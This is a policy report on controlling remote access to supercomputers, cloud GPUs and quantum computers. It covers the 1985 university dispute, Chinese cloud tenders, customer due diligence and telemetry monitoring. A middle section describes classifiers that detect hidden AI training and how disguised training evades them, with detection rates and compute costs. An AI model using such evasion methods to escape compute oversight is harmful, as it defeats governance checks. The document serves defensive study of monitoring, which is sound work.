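But the control depends on where the machine is located. Suppose a company uses ordinary American processors to build three identical supercomputers, each with a peak of 150 petaflops, in Shenzhen, Johor and Virginia. The same engineers in Shenzhen use all three. The end-use rule requires a licence for the processors in the Shenzhen machine but not for those in the other two, even if the supplier knows who will log in. A weapons end-use control could still apply, but only if somebody knows what the engineers are working on.

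The size limit leaves another gap because a 90-petaflop machine falls below it, regardless of location. Several such machines in separate buildings would run one large simulation slowly but could run many moderate-sized ones.

### The 1985 dispute over university supercomputers

The Reagan administration tried to close the same gap in 1985, when the machines were in the United States and the users were visiting scientists. Only American and Japanese companies made supercomputers then, and the two governments had agreed that every foreign sale would prohibit use by anyone from the countries proscribed by COCOM, the Western allies' export control committee. Those countries included the Soviet bloc and China. Japan applied the policy at home too, and had refused three dozen visa applications because of it, according to the State Department's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985), a set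 of secret papers that the CIA has since partly released. The United States had no such policy for machines at home.

The question became urgent that year because the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds academic research, was spending $200 million on supercomputer centres at four universities. The centres were for unclassified work, and foreigners would do much of it.

In a memo of 6 August 1985, William Schneider, the under secretary of state who chaired the government's working committee on the subject, warned that supercomputers could help with nuclear weapons design, anti-submarine warfare and directed-energy weapons. No policy stopped scientists from proscribed countries from using American machines, and they had already received hundreds of hours on them. That was "more than enough time, some contend", for significant military work, though Schneider cited no case of such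 work.

According to his memo, officials also seemed to agree that foreign scientists were unlikely to do military production work on an American machine if they believed that someone would monitor it. Without monitoring, they might try if the work was very important, they could not do it on a less powerful machine, and they had little chance of being caught.

Pentagon officials worried about dual-use research as well as secret programs. Sanger (1985) reported in *Curb on Campus Computers*, for the New York Times, that Soviet scientists had privately asked American colleagues for supercomputer time to model the atmospheric disaster that might follow a nuclear war. Donald Goldstein of the Defense Department saw "an obvious spillover" between such a study and the effects of a nuclear explosion on an American target.

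### The universities refuse

The NSF wrote a clause into its contracts barring citizens of Warsaw Pact countries and China from the new supercomputers. University officials said nobody had warned them. According to *U.S. to Try to Bar Aliens From Supercomputers* (1985), a New York Times report of 30 July, Cornell, Princeton and the University of Illinois refused to endorse the clause. Stephen Bryen, who ran the Pentagon's technology controls, told the newspaper that the government would have lost "the whole export-control battle" if it refused to sell the computers but gave access to them at home.

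The NSF backed down. It first replaced the clause with a promise to follow whatever national policy the government eventually adopted, according to Physics Today's *Limits on NSF supercomputers stir furor on campuses*. The San Diego and Princeton centres accepted this, though Princeton kept the right to withdraw. Illinois and Cornell objected to the new wording too, and the NSF dropped it for them.

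University officials objected mostly on grounds of academic freedom, because they did not want to police their own students and guests. But some also doubted that the danger was real. Academics told Sanger that Soviet scientists would hardly reveal an important military project by running it in the United States, and that they could not get enough computer time for extensive research anyway. Physics Today's *APS opposes proposed restrictions on NSF supercomputers* reports that an NSF official checked the names of 700 lead researchers and found only two, both Czech, whom the policy might exclude.

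Private owners ran 30 of the 65 American supercomputers outside the Defense Department. Most used them only for their own work, but two were already open to any paying customer, according to Schneider's memo. Boeing sold time, and so did Digital Productions, a Hollywood company that leased out its Cray when it was not making graphics for films. Arthur Kusinski, an NSF lawyer, called such sales a loophole that any policy would have to close.

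### Visas and remote terminals

Schneider's committee met on 12 August to consider three options for university and private machines. The government could use visas to bar proscribed nationals altogether. It could bar them but grant exceptions case by case. Or it could let them use the machines indirectly, with each centre's managers screening and monitoring their programs.

The committee's staff preferred the visa system in some respects because it put the burden on the government instead of the centres. They admitted that it would not be fully effective, especially at commercial time-sharing companies, which knew their customers less well than a university. Indirect access would preserve harmless research, but it was complicated and left more room for deception. The staff also saw a diplomatic problem with indirect access, because Washington could not go on demanding full restrictions on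 machines sold abroad if Soviet scientists could readily use supercomputers in America.

The committee chose to consult the universities, starting from a proposal of no access.

Remote terminals were harder to secure because researchers could reach the machines from other campuses over networks such as ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. The staff had proposed physical security for every terminal. The NSF replied that there were far too many, and suggested protecting the "front end" computers through which remote users connected. The committee accepted the other security guidelines but sent the one on terminals back for more thought. Modern cloud providers take an approach similar to the NSF's, controlling the login system but not the customer's laptop.

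In September the NSF's director, Erich Bloch, offered safeguards instead of a ban. The centres would keep the machines in locked rooms, issue passwords, record use by the millisecond and give lists of users to the intelligence agencies. Bloch thought outsiders were a minor threat. He was more concerned that authorised users might get permission to run one program and then run another. He relied on peer review to guard against this. Scientists would read each proposal before granting time, and colleagues would notice if a researcher used far more time than the published results could explain.

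The biggest difference between the machines of 1985 and those for rent today is probably that nobody checks a commercial cloud customer's results against its bill, although the cloud does have passwords and usage records.

The American Physical Society opposed the restrictions on Soviet-bloc scholars in November. By February 1986 the government had "apparently won", according to the Los Angeles Times editorial *Big Brother Wins Another*, which called the restrictions unnecessary and ineffective. The newspaper argued that committees would watch the university machines closely, while private owners could still sell time on theirs to anyone.

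The NSF's programme for sharing research computers, ACCESS (2025), told users in October 2025 that they must not have links to organisations on the Entity List or several other government lists. Universities that get machine time through the programme face a stricter rule than commercial cloud customers, because the Entity List itself restricts items, not services.

### Which military work needed a controlled machine?

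After the Cold War, the American government wanted to know how fast a computer had to be before its export mattered. Goodman and colleagues started from three premises that had to hold for the controls to make sense: some important military problems required fast computers, some hostile countries were capable of working on those problems, and a government could control the computers.

They turned this into a test with two limits, both in Mtops, the measure of theoretical computing speed that export rules then used. The lower limit, which they put at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops in mid-1995, was the speed below which machines were too common and too easy to move for any control to work. The upper limit was the speed at which important military uses began, roughly 7,000 Mtops for research and 10,000 for operations. A threshold made sense only between the two, and cheaper microprocessors were pushing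 the lower limit up.

For the upper limit, they reviewed about 700 Defense Department applications. They could interview only some of the engineers, and asked them which was the slowest machine that would have been enough. The engineers weren't used to this question because they always wanted faster machines, and some of their answers were surprisingly low.

| Project | Speed of machine used (Mtops) | Slowest machine thought adequate (Mtops) |
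|---|---|---|
| F-117A stealth aircraft | 189 | 0.8 |
| A competing design for the stealth bomber that became the B-2 | 189 | 189 |
| F-22 fighter | 958 | Probably 189 |
| A candidate for a new strike aircraft | 4,864 | 3,485 |
| Military weather forecasts | 10,625 | About the same |

Computers were important for stealth aircraft, but a country that wanted to build such aircraft had bigger problems, such as making the materials. First-generation nuclear weapons could be designed without an export-controlled computer, since American scientists had designed theirs with mechanical calculators. Later generations needed both faster computers and test data. Goodman and colleagues thought controls could still slow a nuclear state that wanted to improve its weapons, or to stay confident in old ones without testing them. They no longer considered code-breaking a reason for controls, because networks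 of ordinary workstations could do it.

The most demanding work was in military operations, such as processing radar images in flight or finding submarines by sound. Much of it had to happen on board an aircraft or ship, so a rented machine would help only with developing the software.

Their broader conjecture was that most military applications could already run on machines too common to control, or would be able to before 2000.

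### Looser controls and a disputed study

President Clinton announced relaxed controls in October 1995. According to Georgia Tech's page on *Building on the Basics* (1995), the study supplied much of the basis for the changes. Computer export licences fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997, and exporters took over much of the work of checking customers.

In 1998, *Export Controls*, a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, concluded that the study by Goodman and colleagues lacked evidence that the machines were uncontrollable and had not assessed how countries of concern could use them for military ends. The second criticism seems fair, because the study had mostly examined what American engineers needed, and a foreign programme with less money and more patience might have different needs. Goodman and colleagues had only about three months for the work, and had themselves asked for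 a fuller study of applications.

In *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer found the controls still viable but "much weaker than in the past". They had trouble finding applications that strongly met all three premises: the work was extremely important, a hostile country would probably do it well, and a computer whose export could be controlled would make a major difference. The government loosened the rules again in 1999.

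Computers are now so much faster that the old numbers are almost meaningless. One Mtops is roughly a million arithmetic operations per second, and the fastest machines of 1995 exceeded 100,000 Mtops. A single H100 has a peak of 67 million in FP64, several hundred times as much. In terms of arithmetic speed alone, anyone who rents one chip can therefore do every job that the 1995 study identified as worth protecting.

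Denying a country a large cluster will not stop it from repeating the aircraft designs of the 1980s. But engineers who get more computing power use it to work on harder problems, and for the most demanding work, such as assessing a nuclear stockpile without tests, they can still use the largest machines in existence.

### Who would take the risk

China's nuclear weapons laboratories probably have little reason to rent supercomputers abroad. China already has the LineShine supercomputer, and a foreign operator could copy the laboratories' files. The United States also runs weapons simulations on its own machines, such as El Capitan, a supercomputer at a nuclear weapons laboratory.

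Scientists can also make up for slow computers with better models and algorithms. *High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994) describes how Soviet users, cut off from Western machines, put great effort into both. One co-author headed computational mathematics at Arzamas-16, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and the Russian co-authors considered the effort very successful for high-priority work.

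Schneider's conditions therefore fit the companies and university groups around a weapons programme much better than they fit these laboratories, which can do the work at home. A firm that makes engine parts for missiles may have to queue for time on a national supercomputer behind more important users. Its simulation may be a routine heat or airflow problem, and a cloud company that inspected the files might find nothing to identify a missile.

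Such a firm could usually manage with a slower machine, but waiting costs money. Goodman and colleagues thought programmes often bought the most powerful computers for economic reasons, since long runs leave expensive staff and facilities idle. A contractor that rents 80 H100s for two weeks may get its answer several months sooner than it would on a slower machine.

Some useful military work is hardly secret. Weather forecasting, for example, uses the same basic techniques for civil and military purposes, though the armed forces want finer detail over smaller areas. Renting can also help a weapons programme without any weapons work leaving the country. If a university moves its climate model to a data centre in Johor, it frees time on the supercomputer at home that weapons researchers could use.

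Smaller states have more to gain from renting than China does because they have no machine comparable to LineShine, but they may be less able to use one for nuclear weapons work. More processors cannot replace missing nuclear test data, and a government without that data may also lack people who can write and check the codes. Renting would probably help more with missiles and drones, where flight tests provide data and the calculations resemble civilian engineering. Sanctions keep Iran and North Korea from using American providers, so they would need a front company or a less careful provider elsewhere.

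The sceptics of 1985 had good reason to doubt that anyone would run secret nuclear work on a closely watched university machine. Their argument is weaker for a missile contractor renting from a company that does not usually monitor its customers' work. But these arguments are about motives, and there is much less evidence of what restricted organisations actually rent.

### The tenders of Chinese state institutes

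The best public evidence comes from Chinese procurement notices. VOA's *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI* reports that in August 2024 Reuters journalists reviewed more than 50 tender documents from the previous year and found at least 11 state-linked organisations that had sought restricted American technology or cloud services. Three wanted AI models, such as Anthropic's Claude, and the other eight wanted computing power. The table shows the six that Reuters' *List of Chinese entities who have turned to the cloud* covers in most detail.

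| Organisation | What it sought | Price (yuan) | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), Suzhou institute | 500 servers with eight A100s each | Not reported | None |
| Tsinghua University | At least 10 servers with eight A100s each | Almost 500,000 | AI computing, no project named |
| Southern University of Science and Technology | One server with eight A100s for four months | 196,000 | None |
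| Shenzhen University | Amazon account with A100s and H100s | 200,000 | None |
| Zhejiang Lab | Amazon computing services | 184,000 | Its own language model |
| Fujian Chuanzheng Communications College | Amazon account with access to A100s | 85,000 | Teaching |

None of these organisations stated a weapons purpose, and the tenders do not show that all of them used a foreign machine. Only four of the 11 named Amazon, and one of those wanted Claude. Zhejiang Lab told Reuters that it had not gone ahead, and Amazon said that the Fujian college's contract did not involve restricted chips. Shenzhen University is therefore the clearest case of a state institution paying for restricted chips on a named American cloud. It spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000), which would buy roughly three days on 80 chips at $5 per chip-hour, the price Heim and Egan assumed for H100s.

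The tenders show that state institutions could rent through intermediaries without publicly giving a reason. All four organisations that named Amazon reached it through Chinese companies. Zhejiang Lab said in its tender that it could not get enough computing power from Alibaba, which suggests that even a well-connected institute may look abroad when domestic supply runs short.

The tender records provide much less evidence about weapons laboratories, which would be unlikely to advertise a sensitive job in a public database. A missile contractor might also pay a reseller directly, without a tender. The journalists were looking for AI chips and models, so they could easily have missed a rental of ordinary processors for a physics simulation.

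USTC's request is the most relevant to military use. It asked for 4,000 A100s, which have a combined FP64 peak of about 78 petaflops, not far below the threshold in BIS's definition of a supercomputer. Their total TPP is about 20 million, so renting them from a data centre outside the United States would now require a licence unless the work was exempt. Two months after the tender, the Commerce Department put USTC on the Entity List, partly for its involvement in China's nuclear programme. But USTC is a large university that does a lot of civilian research, and the chips are as suitable for AI as for physics. A computing centre in Hefei, where USTC has its main campus, won the contract. Reuters could not find out whose cloud it used, and the servers may have been in China.

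## Whether providers can tell who is computing what

To refuse a weapons programme, a data centre operator has to know who its customer is or what the customer's jobs are for. It can learn a fair amount about the customer from documents. If it does not read the customer's files, its only evidence about a job is how the machines behave while the job runs.

### What a customer check establishes

A check on a company normally shows that it exists, that the person signing the contract can act for it, who owns it on paper, and whether any of those names are on a government list. It does not show who the company is working for. A real engineering firm with honest owners can take a contract from a missile maker without any change to its documents.

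It is harder for a provider to establish who owns a customer than to confirm that the customer exists. Suppose a Singapore company wants to rent 1,000 H100s. Its only shareholder is a holding company in a second country, which belongs to a fund in a third, and some of the fund's investors are Chinese. The operator needs ownership records from all three countries, some of which may not publish owners' names. If it then learns that a Chinese company holds 40 per cent and nobody holds a majority, it has to judge whether the Chinese company is the ultimate parent. The November 2026 rule calls for due diligence on such stakes, so a wrong judgment could cost the operator money.

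When access is resold, the operator checks the reseller, and the reseller checks its own customer, which may itself be a reseller. Each company can truthfully say it checked its customer, even if nobody checked the people who log in. Tan adds that customers can mask their network addresses. Governments also struggle to identify users. American investigators of Megaspeed have powers that no cloud company has, but the US government has still not said publicly where all of Megaspeed's chips went or who used them.

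Banks have made similar checks for decades. Heim and Egan cite an estimate that compliance cost financial companies in the United States and Canada $56.7 billion in 2022. They expect cloud checks to cost far less, because banks have to check every customer and every transaction over $10,000, whereas the scheme they propose would start at about $350 million of computing. At the same price per chip-hour, the engineering firm's two weeks on 80 H100s would cost about $134,000. A threshold low enough to include that firm would cover many more customers, which would reduce the cost advantage over banking.

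All that spending has not kept shell companies out of banks. Danske Bank's small Estonian branch handled about €200 billion for foreign customers between 2007 and 2015, and the bank later concluded that much of it was suspicious. Heim and Egan hoped that a new US rule requiring companies to report their beneficial owners, which took effect in January 2024, would make ownership information easy to supply. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

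Investigators can also follow money from one bank account to the next because every payment has a sender and a recipient, whereas a computing job has no other party. Checks on cloud customers will therefore probably catch fewer fronts than checks on bank customers do. They still stop anyone who applies under a listed name, and they leave records that investigators can use later.

### What the machines give away

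An operator can observe a lot without opening a customer's files. According to Heim and Egan, customers do not usually share AI chips, so the operator can link each chip's activity to one account.

| What the operator can observe | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips and hours | The most computing the customer could have done | Whether it was one job or many |
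| Power draw | Whether the work is steady, rhythmic or irregular | Which program has that rhythm |
| Network traffic | Whether the chips are working on one problem together | What the numbers describe |
| Memory use | Roughly how big the problem is | What the problem is |
| Activity of the chip's FP64 units | Whether the work is likely to be physics or AI | Whether the physics is civilian |

Nvidia's own monitoring software can report the last of these, and it may be the simplest way to tell a simulation from AI work.

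Power draw distinguishes the two main kinds of AI work, training models and running finished ones, fairly well. Training keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months, as *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes, while power use for running finished models varies randomly with demand. During training, power also rises and falls about once a second, because the chips calculate at high power and then use less while they combine their results.

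Physics simulations also produce regular bursts of network traffic, because the servers exchange data after each step of simulated time. The pattern may differ from that of AI training, since a server simulating an explosion mostly exchanges data with its neighbours, while training combines results from all the chips. *Catch Me If You Can* (Copos and Peisert, 2020) reports that researchers have used such patterns to sort scientific programs by type of calculation.

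### How well classifiers recognise AI training

Most recent research is about detecting whether a chip is training an AI model. The largest test is in Rahman and Tajdari (2026), *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Once a second, they sampled readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature, clock speed and memory use. Of their 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, 867 were training, 352 were running finished models and 185 were other work.

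Their classifier, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees, separated training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It missed 1.1 per cent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the other work. Nearly half the training runs were disguised as something else. When a type of disguise was absent from the data used to build the classifier, it usually still detected more than 90 per cent of the runs disguised that way, but it detected only 43 per cent for the hardest type, whose designers had studied an earlier version of the classifier.

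Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud tenant cannot tamper with the readings. That is reasonable for a virtual machine, but a bare-metal customer might be able to falsify them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided the problem by clamping a sensor around the power cables of one H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier distinguished between training a model, running a model and doing non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for AI models not in its training data.

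The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in the chip's current when it updated the model's weights, because memory speed limits that step. Disguising the training cut its speed by 28 to 69 per cent, so a customer hiding a large run would need many more chips, which would show up on the bill.

A provider could also ask customers what they plan to run and check whether they run something else. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current drawn by an H200 chip while it did permitted work, then flagged anything that looked different. The method caught at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained hidden training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but if it held, 80 chips would produce about nine false alarms an hour. The method could also miss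 hidden training later, with no sign that it had failed, if the chip's operator secretly trained a model while the inspectors were making the initial recordings.

Sensors on every chip would be expensive, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the regular fluctuations that training causes in a whole building's power use. Their detector found at least 96 per cent of undisguised training in five-minute recordings and raised false alarms in 1 per cent of recordings without training. That would mean about three false alarms a day, so they combined evidence from successive recordings, which cut the rate to roughly one per thousand days. The best disguise they found went undetected for a day in 13 per cent of runs, but in small-scale tests it needed 93 per cent more computing to train an equally good model. All the power data came from a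 simulation, and data from a real data centre is likely to be messier.

### Telling physics from AI, and weapons from aircraft

Researchers have tested whether they can tell physics simulations from AI training, but only on a small scale. Rahman and Tajdari's other work included 65 runs of scientific computing, such as simulating the motion of bodies under one another's gravity. That study never used more than eight chips at once, so its results are weak evidence about a simulation spread over dozens of servers. The building-level detector might do worse on such a job because it detects a repeating pattern, whatever its cause. Kimpson and colleagues warn that non-AI programs with a similar cycle would also set it off.

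In the closest thing to a test on weapons-like codes, Copos and Peisert measured the power drawn by a rack of 36 servers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory between 2015 and 2017 while it ran 12 scientific benchmark programs, several of them based on airflow calculations. They ran each program 50 times and trained a classifier to recognise it. At best, the classifier found 95 per cent of a program's runs, and 97 per cent of its identifications of that program were correct. The results were worse for some programs when others were running on the same rack.

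This is encouraging for a supercomputing centre that wants to check whether a user is running the program named on their application form. But nobody in the study tried to avoid detection. Each program also had the same input every time, so the results do not show how much a trace changes when the program simulates something else.

No published study seems to have tried to tell a weapons simulation from a civilian one. This would be hard because the same program can often do both. An engineer might use the same airflow code to calculate how much a spacecraft or a warhead heats up as it re-enters the atmosphere. The equations and the number of grid cells could be the same, and only the shape, materials and flight path would differ. A job's power use and data traffic depend mostly on the amount and type of arithmetic, so the two jobs could look almost identical to a provider that monitored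 only those. Even an operator who opened the input files might need an aerospace engineer to interpret them.

The classifiers may not help much with the November 2026 rule's exemption for recommender systems either. None of these studies tested whether the classifiers could tell a model that recommends videos from one that writes computer code.

### A million jobs

Even a good classifier's alerts will be mostly false if forbidden jobs are rare enough. A large provider could realistically handle a million jobs. One Chinese laboratory, the Shanghai AI Lab, recorded 880,000 jobs in six months of 2023, according to *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026).

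Suppose that 100 of the million jobs are forbidden, and that a classifier makes errors at the same rates as Rahman and Tajdari's. (Theirs looks for training, so this assumes that somebody has built an equally good one for weapons work.) It catches 98.9 per cent of the forbidden jobs, which is 99 of them. It also flags 3.06 per cent of the 999,900 harmless jobs, which is about 30,600. The share of flagged jobs that are really forbidden is:

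share = forbidden jobs flagged ÷ (forbidden jobs flagged + harmless jobs flagged)

About 0.3 per cent of the flags (99 ÷ 30,696) would therefore be correct. In the study, more than 97 per cent were correct, but about three-fifths of its runs were training. The share falls because the runs being sought are much rarer here, not because the classifier is worse.

| False-alarm rate | Forbidden jobs flagged | Harmless jobs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
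|---|---|---|---|
| 3.06% | 99 | 30,597 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |

Spending half an hour on each flag in the first row would take about 15,000 hours, or a year's work for seven or eight people. A large cloud company could afford that, but a reviewer could rarely tell from half an hour with the billing records whether a job was for a missile. Cutting off every flagged customer would stop about 300 harmless jobs for each forbidden one.

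Customer checks can make the classifier much more useful. Suppose a provider uses them to select 10,000 jobs from companies whose ownership is unclear, and half of the forbidden jobs are among them. The same classifier would flag 49 forbidden jobs and about 300 harmless ones, so one flag in seven would be right. But it would never be run on the other 50 forbidden jobs, because the customers who submitted them passed the checks.

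### Hiding work from the operator

Some cloud services prevent the operator from reading a customer's work, mainly to protect trade secrets and personal data. With confidential computing, the chip keeps the customer's data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area that the operator's software cannot access, though the operator can still switch the machine off. Before sending any data, the customer checks a signed statement from the chip identifying the hardware and software that is running, a step known as attestation. If the statement is as expected, the customer sends the decryption key.

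Confidential computing has a fairly small effect on speed. Benchmarks of language models on H100s have generally found slowdowns of less than 10 per cent, mostly from encrypting data moving between the GPU and the CPU. A simulation on many servers might slow down more, because it would also have to encrypt the constant traffic between them. Customers can therefore already keep many jobs private, whether for good or bad reasons.

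Billing records and a sensor on the power cable still work, and attestation could even help with supervision. If a customer agreed to run only an approved program, the chip could confirm compliance without revealing the data. This would suit a company that runs one well-known AI model. It would help less with airflow software, because an honest customer and a missile contractor might both use the same approved program.

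Homomorphic encryption goes further, because the chip computes on encrypted data without ever decrypting it. The customer encrypts the numbers so that adding or multiplying the encrypted versions gives the encrypted form of the right answer. Only the customer has the key, so the customer does not need to trust the operator or the chip maker.

Such calculations commonly run thousands to millions of times slower than normal ones on ordinary processors. Special chips are reducing the gap, and the method is already practical for small tasks such as looking up an entry in a private database. But even at a thousand times slower, the engineering firm's two-week simulation would take 38 years, so the method is not yet a realistic way to hide weapons simulation or AI training.

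### Blind quantum computing

A quantum computer could in principle hide a customer's work without that kind of slowdown, but quantum cloud services do not do this today. *Blind Quantum Computation on a Modular Superconducting Processor* (Song, Knörzer and colleagues, 2026) points out that these services do not guarantee that the data or the algorithm will stay private.

*Universal Blind Quantum Computation* (Broadbent, Fitzsimons and Kashefi, 2008) describes the best-known method. In it, the provider's server links many qubits into a standard grid, then measures them one by one. The program is the list of measurement angles, with later angles depending on earlier results. Every program of a given size uses the same grid, so a provider that doesn't know the true angles can't tell which program it is running.

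The client and the server hide the angles as follows:

1. The client prepares single qubits, turns each one by a secret angle θ chosen at random from 0°, 45°, 90° and so on up to 315°, and sends them to the server.
2. The server links the qubits into the standard grid.
3. For each qubit, the client works out the angle φ that the program needs. It picks a secret random bit r, which is 0 or 1, and sends the server the angle δ = φ + θ + 180° × r.
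4. The server measures the qubit at angle δ and reports a 0 or a 1.
5. If r was 1, the client flips the answer. It then uses the answer to work out later angles.

Suppose the program needs an angle of 90°, the secret angle is 135° and r is 1. The client adds 90°, 135° and 180° and sends the total, 405°, which is the same as 45°. The qubit had already been turned by 135°, which cancels the secret angle, and the client flips the answer to undo the 180°. This gives the client the result of a measurement at 90°. The server receives only 45°, which it could equally have received for any of the eight angles the program might have needed.

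The only information the server gets about the program is an upper limit on its size, from the number of rows and columns in the grid. This privacy does not depend on a mathematical problem being hard to solve. Broadbent and colleagues give the example of a client who uses the server to factor a large number and so break an encryption key. The protocol would hide both the number and the fact that the server was helping to factor one.

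Privacy does not guarantee a correct answer, so *Where to Hide the Traps* (2026) treats the two as separate goals. The client can check for cheating or faults by mixing in "trap" qubits whose results it can predict. *Private quantum computation* (2016) explains that a server can run a grid with N rows using only N + 1 qubits at a time if it links each qubit as late as possible.

The main practical obstacle is that the client has to prepare single qubits and send them to the server over a quantum link, which an ordinary internet connection cannot provide. Broadbent and colleagues also describe a version for a client with only an ordinary computer, but it needs two quantum servers that share entangled qubits and cannot communicate, so a customer would have to trust the two companies running them not to exchange information.

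Laboratories have run blind computations only on a very small scale.

| Year | Place | What ran blind |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | University of Vienna | Tiny examples of two standard algorithms, on four photons |
| 2024 | University of Oxford | Computations on trapped ions, with a fibre link to a separate client |
| 2024 | Harvard University | Gates and a small algorithm on three qubits in two linked servers |
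| 2026 | ETH Zurich | A three-qubit algorithm on superconducting qubits |

The Vienna experiment used light for all its qubits (Physics Today, *A blind quantum computer makes its laboratory debut*, 2012). In the Oxford experiment, the client needed only a simple photon detector (University of Oxford, 2024), so a customer might not need its own quantum computer.

Losing photons makes blind computing very slow. *Universal distributed blind quantum computing with solid-state qubits* (Wei, Stas and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the Harvard experiment, a basic blind operation succeeded about once in a thousand attempts, and one between the two servers about once in a hundred thousand. Because the equipment was imperfect, the servers could also learn about 0.12 of the one bit needed to know which of two operations the client had chosen.

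Song and colleagues avoided the photons by making the client and the server two parts of one device. The client received linked qubits from the server and measured them, so it didn't have to send any information back. The three-qubit algorithm, which checks whether a simple function always gives the same answer, was right about 80 per cent of the time. They estimate it would have been right 97 per cent of the time on the same hardware if the computation had not been hidden from the server. They think larger blind computations could become feasible with realistic improvements, but a laptop can easily run the algorithm they tested, and nobody can yet use the method to hide useful work from a quantum cloud provider.

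### Supervision by customer, volume or purpose

The volume of computing is the easiest thing to supervise, because providers already measure it for billing. Encryption does not hide it, and even a perfectly blind quantum computer would reveal the maximum size of a job. The evidence therefore supports volume thresholds for large AI training runs, where size is some indication of risk. Providers still need to know who their customers are to total the volume correctly, since ten accounts under different names may belong to one company.

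Supervision based on who the customer is has weaker evidence behind it, but it applies to every kind of machine. It is also the only one of the three approaches that could catch a small weapons simulation on rented hardware without inspecting the work. Rules can reasonably require providers to check names against screening lists, ask who owns their customers and make resellers do the same, but passing these checks does not show that a customer is harmless. The checks will work better if governments share what they know about front companies.

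The case for supervising cloud customers by purpose depends on how specific that purpose is. Classifiers are already good enough to help check whether a large customer that claims to be running finished models is training new ones, as long as a flag leads to questions rather than an automatic cut-off. No published evidence supports using them to find weapons work. With SaaS, however, a provider willing to look could notice that the wing in an airflow simulation belonged to a missile.

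Commercial providers could partly check what their customers are computing by copying a practice from scientific computing centres. Copos and Peisert describe how applicants for time on open research machines list the programs they expect to use and sign an agreement about what they may do. A cloud company could ask the same of customers with unclear owners or unusually large orders, and compare their declarations with the machines' behaviour. That might expose a customer who declared an airflow simulation and trained a language model, though probably not one who declared a simulation of an airliner and used the same program to simulate a missile.

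## Quantum computing as a service: what it can do and which rules reach it

A quantum cloud provider usually knows more about a customer's job than a company that rents out servers, because its software has to read every step of the job before the machine can run it. US law controls the sale of the most advanced quantum computers but barely restricts their remote use. This gap matters little while the machines are too small to break modern encryption, but researchers keep lowering their estimates of how large a machine would have to be to break it.

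### From circuit to counts

A simple job needs only two qubits. The circuit first puts one qubit into a state that gives 0 or 1 with equal probability when measured. It then applies a controlled-NOT (C-NOT) gate, which flips the second qubit if the first is 1. On a perfect machine, the result is 00 half the time, 11 half the time, and never 01 or 10. The job runs as follows:

1. The customer writes the circuit on an ordinary computer, often with a free library such as IBM's Qiskit, and sends it over the internet.
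2. The provider's compiler translates the circuit into gates that the chosen machine can perform. If two qubits have to interact but aren't neighbours, the compiler adds swaps, which usually cost three C-NOTs each.
3. The job waits in a queue, sometimes for seconds and sometimes for hours.
4. The machine sets the qubits to 0, applies the gates and measures the qubits. It repeats this for as many shots as the customer ordered.
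5. The customer receives a table of counts. For 1,000 shots, it might show 490 for 00, 487 for 11, 12 for 01 and 11 for 10.

The 23 impossible answers are due to errors in the machine. The small difference between 490 and 487 could be chance. For an outcome with probability p, the typical random error in its measured share after N shots is:

random error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ N)

Here that is about 1.6 percentage points, and halving it would take four times as many shots.

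More shots do not remove the machine's own errors, which build up as circuits get longer. If each gate fails with probability e, a circuit of g gates runs without any error with probability:

chance of a clean run = (1 − e)^g

With one error per 1,000 gates, a circuit of 1,000 gates runs without an error 37 per cent of the time, and a circuit of 10,000 gates about once in 22,000 runs. Programmers can partly correct for this by running variations of a circuit and estimating what an error-free machine would have returned.

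Renting is the normal way to use quantum computers because owning one is expensive and difficult. A superconducting processor typically works at 0.02 degrees above absolute zero or colder, and a trapped-ion machine needs lasers and a vacuum chamber. Specialists have to recalibrate either kind often, and a better model may come out within a year or two. Most customers need only minutes of machine time. In 2025, IBM charged $96 a minute without a subscription.

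### Who may log in

IBM rents out its own superconducting machines. Amazon Braket and Microsoft's Azure Quantum mainly give access to other companies' hardware. IonQ, an American maker of trapped-ion computers, sells time directly and through such platforms.

Providers decide for themselves how strictly to screen customers. *Export Compliance*, from Open Quantum, an American platform that sends jobs to several hardware companies, describes a fairly light check. New users give their country and say whether they are individuals, academics or company users. The platform compares accounts with the US government's combined list of restricted parties, and a person reviews possible matches. The platform also refuses service where it believes US sanctions or export controls require it to, and forbids weapons development.

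*Technology Controls to Contain China's Quantum Ambitions Are Here* (Huber, 2024) reported in August 2024 that IBM's quantum cloud blocked Chinese internet addresses. This blunter approach excludes a student in Shanghai as well as a weapons laboratory, and either could get around it by connecting through another country. Huber cites the block as an effect of export controls, but BIS's advisory opinions on cloud computing did not require it.

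Chinese customers can also use domestic services. Origin Quantum, a Hefei company on the US Entity List, opened its 72-qubit Wukong machine to users worldwide in January 2024, and China Telecom's Tianyan platform accepts foreign users too. Huber notes that Origin claimed to have sourced 80 per cent of its technology within China. Chinese researchers can therefore still learn quantum programming on real hardware when an American block denies them particular machines.

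### The US hardware thresholds

The US controls on buying a quantum computer depend on its number of qubits and its C-NOT error. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) sets eight pairs of thresholds under entry 4A906:

| Physical qubits | Controlled if the average C-NOT error is at most |
|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 0.01% |
| 100 to 199 | 0.1% |
| 200 to 349 | 0.2% |
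| 350 to 499 | 0.3% |
| 500 to 699 | 0.4% |
| 700 to 1,099 | 0.5% |
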